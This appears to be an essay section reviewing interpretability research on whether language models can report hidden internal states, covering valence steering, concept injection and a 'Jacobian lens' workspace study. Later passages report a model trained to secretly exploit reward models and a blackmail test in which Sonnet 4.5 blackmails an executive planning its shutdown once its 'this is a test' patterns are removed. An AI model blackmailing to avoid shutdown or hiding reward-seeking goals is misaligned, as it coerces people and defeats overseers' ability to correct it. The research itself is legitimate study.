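Comparing a model's reports with its choices can show that they disagree, but not what the reports left out. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can read these numbers, and they can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to them. Steering puts the model into a state that nobody has described to it, and researchers can then check whether that state affects its choices and whether it appears in its reports.

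### Two zones with meaningless names

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven openly available models towards good states by adding a single pattern for valence (how good or bad a state is), and towards bad states by subtracting it. To find the pattern, they had another language model write 448 short passages about states such as contentment, relief, frustration and dread. They ran the passages through each model, averaged the activations at its middle layer, and subtracted the average for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones. They then removed from the result any patterns that were also prominent in neutral text.

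In each session, the model "visited" each of two arbitrarily labelled zones, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during its visits to one zone. They then switched the steering off and told the model to choose which zone to continue in. OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, favoured the steered zone more when the steering had been more positive. This effect could arise without any hidden influence, because the model could read its own descriptions when it chose, and under negative steering it had written about oppressive silence and flickering lights.

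To remove this clue, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished conversation through the model again and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and uses them when processing later tokens. The steering therefore left a trace in the cache without changing the text. This trace is the hidden state in the paper's title.

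They measured its effect by the margin

m = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

where each p is the probability that the model names that zone. In one session, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with positive steering. The odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although nothing visible in the conversation had changed. The model would probably have picked this zone anyway, but across 160 sessions the average margin rose with the steering.

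The effect was robust in five of the seven models. Random patterns of the same size generally had much smaller effects, as did patterns for indoor and outdoor, large and small, or fast and slow. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in those five models, so steering had not just made the model more likely to output one label. Most models could still repeat the zones' descriptions accurately, which suggests steering hadn't disrupted their memory of the zones. These are good controls, but they concern choices between places that mean nothing to the model.

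Berg and Kaiser also tested OLMo at successive stages of its training. The valence pattern was almost the same at every stage, but it had little influence on the model's choices until developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers. Developers use this kind of training to improve answers, so the influence of valence on other choices was probably a side effect.

### What the model could have reported

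The hidden state gives the model a preference for a zone. The model can report that preference because it chooses by naming the zone, but it may not know why it prefers it. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right could say which ones they preferred but may not have known why.

The state also seems to make the zone attractive rather than give the model a memory of having felt good there. In some conversations, a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering the passages about her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, shifted at least as much as the model's own choice. A model that reported "Zone K7 seems better" would therefore describe the effect fairly well, but "I felt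 good in Zone K7" would go beyond the evidence. This is close to Ashwell's suggestion that people learn what they want from how attractive things look to them.

In another experiment, OLMo had a tool that could clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random patterns. It rarely used another tool to give itself positive steering. In one conversation, it wrote that it had no personal experiences and couldn't say how the session was going for it, then cleared the negative steering in the same reply.

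The model denied only that it had experiences, so this is not an example of a desire that the model denies having. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of the hidden state from those of the text, so the model may sometimes have reacted to the tone of its own earlier replies.

Berg and Kaiser measured choices because training can shape what a model says about itself. They did not systematically test whether models could report the hidden state. A direct test would use the conversations with identical text and ask the model whether anything had differed between its visits to the two zones. If steering changed the model's choices but not its answers, the model would be acting on a state it couldn't report, at least in response to that question.

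### An implanted thought

Other researchers have directly asked models about implanted states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced a method called concept injection. To get an activation pattern for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

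Steering can make a model output the injected word even if it hasn't detected the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's released models never falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injected patterns didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so its reports weren't just the result of a general bias towards "yes".

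The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Lindsey was one of the researchers, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation. Detection also varied by concept. Of 500 concepts, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A model's access to one of its states is therefore little evidence about its access to the rest.

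*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced the detection result in large open models but found that the models often couldn't identify what they had detected. They tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. This is a serious limitation for knowledge of desires, because an agent could detect that it wants something and still be wrong about what it wants. Issa, who couldn't tell what she was hungry for, would have made the same mistake if she had announced that she wanted an apple.

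Models can also fail to report information that they have. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and later asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about them. The model detected only 0.3% of the injections in its answers. But when the researchers translated its intermediate activations into words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate in its answers rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

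The answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry about 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong. Still, its original denials didn't show that it lacked the information. According to Berg and Kaiser, this ability depends on the key-value cache, which is also where their steering left its trace. A model might therefore be able to report hidden valence if asked in the right way, though valence may be harder to detect than a concept.

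Another of Lindsey's experiments is almost the reverse of choice blindness. The model read a sentence and was supposed to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the answer, the model called the answer an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect.

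Lindsey changed the record of what the model had been about to say, rather than the result of a choice. The model evidently used that record, which is evidence of real access to its own states, but the record was false and so led the model to a false belief.

### Words a model is ready to say

Which internal states a model can report may depend on how its network represents them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly without access to one another. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

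They looked for the workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose h is the list of activations at some layer, and a researcher changes it slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final activations, which determine the model's next word. The lens uses the average size and direction of this effect:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

The average covers a thousand texts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into words, as the model normally does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. The top words are those that h would tend to make the model say, now or later, in a typical context. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" ranks high, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

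Typically, about 25 of the patterns for these words are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The patterns behave like a workspace only in the middle layers, from roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

To test whether these patterns control what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport. It was about to answer "soccer", but when they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it said "rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of word patterns, which carried 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

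The same patterns also influence reasoning. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six, and similar swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of 50 questions. This is more surprising than the effect on reports, because the researchers had defined the patterns by their effect on what the model says.

Finally, they disabled some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They chose the 1% that best relayed the word patterns. The rate at which the model reported an injected thought fell from 54% to 9%, while its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce the reports.

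The comparison with the brain is limited because the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, whereas information in these models passes through the layers in one direction for each token. The lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the workspace only approximately. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, discussed the work with Lindsey before publication, and they note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

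### What stays outside

Much of a model's processing doesn't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the activation pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Another part of its activations must also have carried information about the language, and that part controlled the continuation but not the answers.

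Information can also enter the workspace on demand. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, even though no number appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the number appeared and the model could report it. In Williamson's terms, the model may have been in a position to know the line length all along, but it needed the question to bring that information into the workspace.

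A preference can affect the workspace without affecting what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then filled in the option it had rejected as its answer and let it continue. In 88% of cases it argued for that option, like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't picked. Yet immediately after the forced choice, "BUT" ranked high among the words it was ready to say. This signal was much weaker when the researchers filled in its preferred option or a factual error. When the filled-in answer was a factual error or an obviously mistaken claim about other people's preferences, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

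The word shows that something in the model registered a conflict, much as widened pupils did in participants who noticed a swap and said nothing. The model wasn't ignorant of its preference, which it had stated when the researchers first asked, but it didn't use that information to object.

The lens also revealed traces of an objective in a model trained to secretly exploit reward models, like the one whose goal the adapter had failed to bring out. "Reward" and "bias" ranked among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. They never did in a comparison model without this training. But these two words don't establish what the model's goal is. It might be ready to say "reward" because it wants reward or because its training contained many documents about reward.

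Some of the internal states that the lens detects steer the model's choices. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens's output. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 after the researchers removed the patterns for these words. The patterns represented a belief that the situation was a test. The model often mentioned this belief in its written reasoning, so in this case it reported a state that influenced its choices.

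### A remainder without modules

The argument from modules assumes that a mind has separate parts. Gurnee and colleagues found no clear evidence of such parts in these networks, but they did find a small portion of internal states that can be reported and a large remainder that can't. Both are in the same layers, and information can pass from one to the other when the task requires it. A mind can therefore have the kind of limit the argument requires without a physical division like a cut corpus callosum.

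Much of the remainder seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so it need not contain desires. Self-omniscience depends on whether some state outside the workspace disposes the model to choose one thing over another, and whether the model could bring that state into the workspace if asked. Gurnee and colleagues allow that a well-practised harmful behaviour might run entirely outside the workspace.

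To find out, researchers could combine the two lines of research by splitting the valence pattern into a part made of word patterns and a remainder, steering a model with each part separately, and measuring both its choices and its reports. If the remainder changed the model's choices but no prompt got the model to report it, something the model couldn't put into words would be influencing its preferences. If only the word patterns changed its choices, the model could probably report hidden valence. Berg and Kaiser propose a related test, which would replace the words active in the workspace with positive or negative ones and look for a lasting trace in the cache.

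### Giving the readings back to the model

A researcher who sees "BUT" in the lens knows something about the model that its output hasn't shown. The model gains no self-knowledge from this, just as a patient gains none from a brain scan if they never hear the result. But the researcher could put the reading in the model's prompt. If the reading was reliable and the model believed it for that reason, the model would know something about its own state, which would count towards self-omniscience.

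A model that learned about its internal state from a printout placed in its prompt wouldn't be introspecting, because anyone with the same printout could know the same thing. Lindsey requires an introspective report to depend on the internal state through an internal route, and a reading that passes through a researcher's screen doesn't meet the spirit of that condition. The model would be in Issa's position when Rudy tells her that she wants ice cream.

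If a designer instead built the lens into the system, so that the model automatically used it whenever it described itself, the lens would be much like Armstrong's self-scanning process, and it would be natural to treat it as part of the agent. Its readings would be the agent's own evidence, though they could still be wrong. They would also need interpreting, because the lens outputs words rather than desires.

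Showing a model a reading of its internal state might also change that state. In the Quine Test, models that read their own self-descriptions moved away from their usual choices, and a model told that it preferred cheap food might begin to prefer it more. A researcher could check for this by giving the model false readings on randomly chosen trials. If its choices followed the false readings, agreement between its reports and choices would be poor evidence that it had known its preference before it saw a reading.

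Lindsey discusses an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that comes close to this kind of feedback. They showed models example sentences with labels based on how strongly a chosen pattern appeared in the model's own activations. The models learned to predict the label for new sentences, and could also strengthen or weaken the pattern on request. Lindsey points out that the models might have learned what the sentences with each label had in common, without tracking their activations. To rule this out, researchers could keep a sentence the same and change only the activations. If the predicted label changed to match, the model would be tracking its own state.
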